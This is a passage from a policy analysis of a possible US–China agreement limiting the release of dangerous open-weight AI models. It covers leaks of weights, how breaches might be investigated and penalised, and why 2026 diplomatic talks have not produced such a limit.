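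GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code, blocks files larger than 100 megabytes in ordinary projects. People therefore use it mostly for the software that runs a model and for links to the weights. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to forbid those links too.

People also share copies of model weights outside American hosting sites. Alibaba runs its own model-sharing site, ModelScope. Anyone can also post weights as a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other without a central site. In 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about two weeks someone had posted the weights as a torrent. Mistral later published one of its own models by torrent.

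The size of a large model is only a modest obstacle to copying it. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters take up 320 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can download that in 43 minutes, and the files fit on a portable disk.

Checks by hosting sites would still reduce ordinary use. Many businesses would have to rent hardware from a cloud company to run a very large model, and that company could also ask for a certificate. A well-funded criminal group with its own servers could avoid both checks.

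### A breach, hour by hour

Suppose the agreement is in force and a Chinese developer's model has failed its hacking test. At 8 p.m. on a Friday, an anonymous account posts the weights as a torrent. People with fast connections have complete copies by 9 p.m. By midnight, researchers notice that the model's answers match those of the developer's online service. Hugging Face deletes several copies on Saturday morning, but the torrent keeps spreading. CAISI also has the weights but needs several days to test them.

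American officials would soon know that the weights were public and roughly where they came from, but not who had posted them. Hackers might have stolen the weights, an employee might have leaked them, or managers might have staged a leak to win users while avoiding blame. Officials would have no such doubt if the company had posted the model from its official account, with a licence and a press release.

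Server logs could show who copied the files. The files themselves might also help distinguish theft from a planned release, because a thief may take an unfinished internal version, while a company would probably prepare a clean one before publishing. China's registration records would show whether the company had planned to publish. Nearly all this evidence would be in China.

The company's own behaviour would also be informative. Suppose American officials initially think that one such leak in five is staged. Suppose also that a company reports a real theft within a day 80% of the time, but a company that staged one does so only 30% of the time. After a prompt report, the probability that the leak was staged is

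(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 9%.

If the company stays silent, it is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 47%.

These numbers are invented, and a dishonest company that understood the reasoning would also report promptly. Still, a duty to report leaks quickly would give the other government more evidence to judge than the leak alone.

In July, Chinese officials discussed making any leak of weights a national security offence. This would give companies a strong reason to protect their weights, but it might also tempt them to hide a theft. Chinese investigators would probably keep the case secret, which would make it hard to convince Washington that they had investigated honestly.

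### Choosing a response

| Response | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Gives hospitals and banks time to repair software | Does not remove the weights |
| Investigation | Separates a theft from a deliberate release | Depends on evidence held by one side |
| Penalty on the developer | Makes the next breach less attractive | The developer's own government has to impose it |
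| Suspension of the other side's duty | Denies the violator a lasting advantage | Can put a second dangerous model in circulation |
| Trade measures | Put pressure on a government that will not act | Slow, and can spread to other disputes |

Notification should come first, because defenders need the warning whatever the cause. The two governments could use the incident channel they agreed on in September.

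The right penalty depends on how easily investigators can prove what happened. If a company gains G from a release and expects to be fined F with probability *q*, the fine deters it only if

*q* × F > G.

Suppose a company gains $100 million by releasing a model's weights. If it uses its official account, investigators are almost certain to prove the violation, so a fine slightly above $100 million is enough to deter it. If investigators can prove only one staged leak in five, the fine has to exceed $500 million. Governments could avoid having to prove that a leak was staged by punishing poor security whatever the cause of the leak, though this would sometimes penalise a company that had taken reasonable care.

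Both governments have shown they can put heavy pressure on companies. The United States has threatened criminal charges. In April 2026, China's state planner ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of the Chinese-founded start-up Manus, The Straits Times reports. To enforce a shared limit, each government would have to be willing to use that power against a successful company of its own.

If a Chinese company's weights leaked and American developers responded by publishing equally dangerous ones, they would add to the harm in both countries. Washington could instead suspend something it can restore, such as the exchange of test results. It would make sense to reserve even this for a deliberate release or a refusal to investigate, since otherwise hackers from a third country could wreck the agreement by stealing one company's weights.

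Trade measures suit cases where Beijing protects the developer. The United States could bar the company from American customers, hosting sites and suppliers. The threat is weaker if Washington has already imposed such measures for other reasons, as it did when the Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its trade blacklist in January 2025.

### Secret cheating and public release

R Street opposes an AI agreement with China and argues that nobody could detect cheating. McGuire also thinks an effective agreement is impossible to verify for now. Their doubts apply most strongly to a limit on training, because a developer can train a model in an ordinary-looking data centre and never show it to anyone.

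A release threshold would still allow companies to train models privately, so neither government would have to search the other's data centres. Only publishing the weights of a model above the threshold would breach the limit, and that is hard to hide because strangers have to be able to find and download them. A company that publishes weights to win users also has to identify itself as the developer.

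A company could still cheat by privately giving the weights to fifty foreign partners. This would spread the model widely without a public release, and the other government might never learn about the transfers.

The visibility of a weight release helps enforcement mainly by deterring developers who expect to be punished. It would not deter a thief or an angry employee who expected to remain anonymous. To prevent those leaks, the agreement would depend on how well each developer guarded the weights it had promised not to publish.

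## Why neither government has adopted a shared limit

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI risks on and off since May 2024, but nothing they have announced would stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. Some of the reasons are on record in speeches, policy documents and official accounts of the talks, but outsiders have inferred others, especially Beijing's motives.

### What the official talks produced

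| Date | Occasion | Result on AI | Position on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First official AI talks, Geneva | Each side aired its complaints | None announced |
| May 2026 | Trump–Xi summit, Beijing | Plans for a dialogue and a protocol on misuse | None announced |
| July 2026 | Statement by Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) | Support for open models with strong security | In favour |
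| September 2026 | Talks in New York, then a summit in Washington | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | None announced |
| November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen | Agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions | None announced |

In Geneva, the American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks before President Biden left office.

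At the Beijing summit two years later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). A ransomware gang can most easily exploit a model that it can download, so a serious protocol would have to address open releases. But best practices could also mean better security around closed models, and Bessent did not say which he meant. In the same interview, he said that he did not want to stifle innovation and that it was of the utmost importance for the United States to keep its lead.

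The APEC statement of July 2026 is the only item in the table that takes a position on open models, and it supports them. APEC, whose 21 members include the United States and China, works by consensus, so both governments could presumably accept the wording. The phrase "strong security" might one day cover a test before release, but it does not commit any member to one.

### The September agreement

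On 20 September 2026, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

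After the presidents met in Washington later that week, both governments announced the incident channel and scheduled another AI dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Its fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

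Bessent wants each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. The channel would do little about a planned release, because a company that lawfully publishes a powerful model has not had an incident.

An alert system also works only if the other government responds. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system has the advantage of not requiring strategic trust first. The two governments only have to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. A release limit would require more trust, because each government would have to hold back its own companies while relying on the other to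 do the same.

One possible benefit of running the dialogue through the trade consultations is that China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), which is close to the talks, administers the country's export controls and could one day withhold a licence for a dangerous release. The US Treasury has no similar power over American developers.

### Whether the November round took place

On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Of the publicly stated plans for the talks, this came closest to a release limit, because such a limit would first require testing models before release.

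Secretary of State Marco Rubio was less encouraging the same day. He said that each side had heard the other's views in technical-level conversations and that there was nothing to announce (Prokerala, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump proposed cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. The account does not mention a session of the AI dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or open models.

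After he returned, Bessent named a different result, that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account describes a separate round of expert talks or mentions testing, though experts may have met privately. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

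Like the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, the agreement required little of either government, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition. He treated Chinese models separately, arguing that American laboratories' best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks was to stay ahead.

### Washington's support for open models

The clearest documented reason for American reluctance is that federal policy favours open models. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, says the country needs leading open models "founded on American values". Start-ups can build on such models without depending on a closed provider, and businesses can use them without sending sensitive data to another company. The plan adds that open models have strategic value because they could become global standards. It leaves the choice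 between open and closed release to the developer.

The plan also asks CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Its support for openness may therefore allow a narrow exception, but the plan proposes no limit on publishing model weights.

Technology companies made the same argument in their July 2026 letter defending open weights. The letter shows that a broad restriction would meet organised opposition. It is weaker evidence of opposition to a narrow one, since a company that relies on cheap open models for customer service may not object to withholding a model that can attack power grids.

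In August the White House left open models out of its voluntary review of advanced AI. If Beijing offered to block any Chinese model that failed an agreed hacking test, provided Washington did the same, the administration would have to extend its review to open models, make the review compulsory, and find a legal basis for stopping an American company from publishing a model. It could not credibly make the promise until it had done at least some of this.

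It is less certain why the White House left open models out of the framework. Chan infers that the administration feared a closed AI oligopoly, which fits its public support for open models. But officials may simply have been undecided, since they told companies they might extend the framework later.

### The administration's dislike of new rules

Trump has given a reason that also applies to closed models. On the morning of the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Department of Justice was the country's guardrail (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The Straits Times reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

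Relying on prosecutors means punishing people after they have misused a model. This works for a fraudster in Ohio, but American prosecutors cannot easily reach hackers in a country that refuses to extradite them.

Trump also claimed that China shared his position. A few hours later, standing beside him, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) presented the summit as Xi urging safeguards and Trump resisting curbs. Their positions differed less on open weights than on AI in general, because Xi did not propose to stop Chinese companies from publishing their models. Trump could have agreed with everything Xi said without changing anything about releases.

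The administration objects in particular to international bodies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, supported the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Trump repeated his opposition to global rules at the APEC meeting in November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States had already declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration in February 2025, which China signed.

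The US and China could share a release limit without creating a world regulator. Congress could pass a law and China could issue its own rule, and each country could repeal its version if the other stopped enforcing. This would address the objection to global government but not the wish to avoid new rules altogether, which seems stronger.

### Restricting the use of Chinese models

American officials and legislators have focused more on keeping Chinese models out of the United States than on negotiating limits on what China publishes. In early 2025, several federal agencies and states barred DeepSeek's app from government devices. That June, members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop federal agencies from using AI from China and certain other countries, with some exceptions.

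These measures respond to real concerns. An app can send confidential data to China, a model may write code with hidden flaws, and an agency that depends on a foreign supplier may find it hard to switch. They are also much easier to adopt than a shared limit, because the US government doesn't need China's agreement and already has some of the legal authority. The Commerce Department can block technology from foreign adversaries on security grounds. It used that power against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024 and against Chinese technology for internet-connected cars in January 2025.

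There is no public evidence that anyone weighed use bans against a mutual threshold before officials chose the bans.

A broad US ban on private use of Chinese models might make a shared limit harder to reach. One reason for a Chinese developer to accept safety rules is to keep its American customers. If Washington barred the developer from the US market regardless of what its models could do, the developer would have less to lose by releasing a dangerous one.

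### Competing with Chinese releases

The US wish to compete is well documented, since both the AI Action Plan and Bessent's remarks treat leadership as a goal. But that wish is not clearly a reason to oppose a limit. A threshold just above today's best open models would affect Chinese developers first, because they publish the strongest open models.

American open-model companies would have reasons to oppose a shared limit. A start-up that raised money to overtake Moonshot could catch up just as the permitted level stopped rising. Meta, which plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, could face the same problem. A limit that weakened these companies' Chinese rivals would also strengthen OpenAI and Anthropic.

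Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, raised the objection at the UN Security Council in September, arguing that control of AI by a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. Roytburg adds that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the extensive testing requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic favour.

Public funding for tests would reduce that advantage. A government laboratory could run the expensive worst-case test for a small developer, and a high threshold would exempt most developers. Neither measure would fully satisfy Delangue, because a few companies would still own the models above the threshold.

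### Why Beijing wants to keep publishing

China's stated policy also supports open models. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China presented in Shanghai in July 2025, calls for cross-border open-source communities and for safety rules within them. A State Council plan the following month promoted open-source AI at home. In a July 2026 speech, Xi again paired openness with control.

Openness also supports China's diplomacy. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg, the organization appeals to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". A Chinese promise to withhold its strongest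 models would look to such partners much like the American controls that Beijing criticises.

That reading of Beijing's interests is based on its public statements. The link between open releases and American chip controls is more of an inference, though a reasonable one, since foreign cloud companies can run published weights for customers the developer has too few chips to serve.

New American controls may have made publishing weights more valuable to Chinese developers. AsiaOne reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A developer that loses its rented servers in another country cannot easily keep offering a closed service there, but it can still publish the weights and let a local company run them.

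Developers could get some of the reach of an open release without publishing the weights. Moonshot, for example, might give a powerful model to a few foreign cloud companies under contracts that forbid them to pass on the weights. Customers abroad could then use the model, and Moonshot could earn fees. Beijing would have to change its draft export rules for such contracts to replace open releases, because the draft treats publication more leniently than installation on a foreign customer's servers.

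### What might change Beijing's mind

Graham Webster, writing in Tech Policy Press, takes the steady flow of open releases as a sign that Chinese officials do not yet consider the risk unacceptable. Kimi K3's weak results in the British and American hacking tests and the cost of the hardware that the largest models need, both reported in his article, help explain why they might think so.

This is inferred from how officials have acted, because the Chinese government has not published its assessment. Officials may have had other reasons for allowing the release of Kimi K3. They may value open models enough to accept a serious risk, or the agencies responsible may disagree about who could stop a release.

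Webster's two facts also apply less well to newer models. GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than Kimi K3 and needs far less memory, because it has about a ninth as many parameters. Z.ai still published it, after a two-week delay. Either officials remained comfortable with a model that was better at hacking and cheaper to run, or they did not judge the danger mainly by those two measures.

Two developments would test this explanation better. One is a major attack inside China by people using a Chinese open model, because the government would then face harm that has so far fallen largely on others. The other is an open model, from any country, that gives amateurs real help with a biological weapon, because China could not expect an epidemic to spare its own population.

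Beijing could act without Washington, for example by refusing licences for the most dangerous models and leaving the rest alone. This would be compatible with Xi's combination of openness and control, and would put China's half of a shared limit in place. But American open releases would remain outside Chinese control, which would give Beijing a reason to raise the matter in the talks.

### Fear of a permanent second place

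Lim and Kok report that Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told them that China sees a "zero sum" attitude in Washington as the main problem. Chinese officials have objected to restrictions in general, so how much the objection explains China's position on open weights specifically is a matter of judgment.

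American statements give Beijing some grounds to suspect that American proposals for restraint are meant to keep China second. In May, Bessent said China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and insisted that the lead must continue. In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on safety grounds and also warned that a Chinese lead would pose grave danger to the world.

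A release threshold is less open than a limit on training to the charge that it would keep China behind, because Chinese companies could overtake the United States while keeping every dangerous model private. But identical rules would still hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, since they rely more on open releases to win customers. Xi's government might therefore want something in return, perhaps easier access to chips, which Roytburg lists among Xi's main requests in September.

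Trading chip access for a limit would be difficult. Bessent kept chip controls out of the talks, and better chips would help Chinese companies build the more capable models that the limit is meant to contain. Offering chips that China can already buy under licence might not be enough. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy, because they are trying to develop their own.

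### Disputes over copying and chips

On 8 September 2026, twelve days before the New York talks, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. According to Lim and Kok, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the six and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

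The dispute complicates a release limit because those three companies are among the developers that would have to comply. American officials would be asking Beijing to vouch for the tests of companies that they accuse of theft with Beijing's knowledge. Chinese officials could see a limit as a second way to protect American companies from competition.

Yet the American complaint about copying also gives Washington a reason to want a shared limit. If a Chinese company copies a dangerous capability from a closed American model and releases the resulting weights, the American company achieves little by keeping its own weights private. A shared limit would require the Chinese company to keep its weights private too. It would not compensate the American company, so the commercial dispute could continue.

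Disputes over chip controls are also an obstacle. The AI dialogue sits within the trade consultations, so a breakdown in trade relations could easily interrupt it. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm gestures between the presidents but continued disagreement over chips and export controls. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal could strain relations again.

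The United States and China need not settle their quarrel over chips before agreeing on a release threshold, since rivals have limited dangerous technology during worse disputes. In May 1972, President Nixon signed the first agreements to limit Soviet and American nuclear arms less than three weeks after he ordered the mining of North Vietnam's ports, which Soviet ships used. The comparison is imperfect because the American and Soviet governments owned the missiles and could count many of them by satellite, whereas most of the strongest open models belong to private companies that want customers to have them.

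### Different meanings of AI safety

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, and Chinese rules for generative AI apply it to political content as well as physical danger. A 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee lists 31 risks for AI services, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". If a shared test used that list, an American model could fail for criticising the Communist Party.

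American policy also mixes political concerns with safety concerns. The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, so CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek covered party narratives as well as hacking and resistance to misuse. A Chinese official could reasonably ask which of these results would count in a safety agreement.

The administration's new term for AI may cause further confusion. Stan, citing the White House, reports that Trump and Xi agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but in Xiong's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi speaks of artificial intelligence. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so a rule about releasing it could cover every model or none that exists today, depending on which meaning it used.

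Negotiators can avoid most of this by leaving out the broad terms and testing models for narrow dangers, such as help with making a known pathogen. Xi's phrase about human control is less useful for limiting the release of weights, because it suits weapons and systems that act on their own, and a person who uses an open model to plan an attack is in control of it.

### The case for leaving open models off the agenda

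MacCarthy and Schonander would delay restrictions on release until the two sides had rebuilt some trust, and later events partly support this view. The governments agreed on an incident channel and on military decisions, where neither had to give up a commercial advantage. Chen told Ng that both sides may prefer to start with something easy, such as farm trade, because results build trust.

An American demand for limits on open weights would also be awkward while the White House exempts them from its own review. Beijing could ask why Chinese companies should accept a restriction that American companies do not face. It might then treat the rest of the safety agenda as an attempt to slow China down, which could set back the modest progress on incidents.

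But a later agreement cannot withdraw weights that developers publish while the governments wait. Between the May summit and the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese developers published the weights of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most negotiations don't have this problem. If talks on tariffs take another year, for example, the governments can still lower the tariffs afterwards. MacCarthy and Schonander's order of business is therefore safest if the next few open models are not much more dangerous than the last, which nobody can guarantee.

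Easy agreements also may not lead to hard ones. Two governments could exchange alerts for years without becoming more willing to block a popular model. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, expects the alert system to change little about the competition, since companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage.

The governments could discuss open models without starting with a ban. Bessent's agenda for November already included testing before release, which applies to open and closed models alike. Experts could discuss what extra checks a developer should make before publishing weights instead of only selling access, such as whether a few days of further training would restore a dangerous skill. Beijing could discuss this without promising to withhold any weights, and Washington would have to consider the models that its August framework leaves out.

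Amodei proposed another starting point to the Security Council in September, an agreement not to use AI to make biological weapons. The agreement alone would not restrict which models developers could publish, and terrorists would ignore it. But a government that had signed it would find it harder to justify allowing the release of a model that had failed a test for biological weapons risk.

Harjani also notes that the alert plan gives private companies no role. This would be a greater weakness in talks about open weights, because Moonshot and Z.ai know what they plan to publish and when. Officials who leave them out may not learn of the next release until the weights are available to download.
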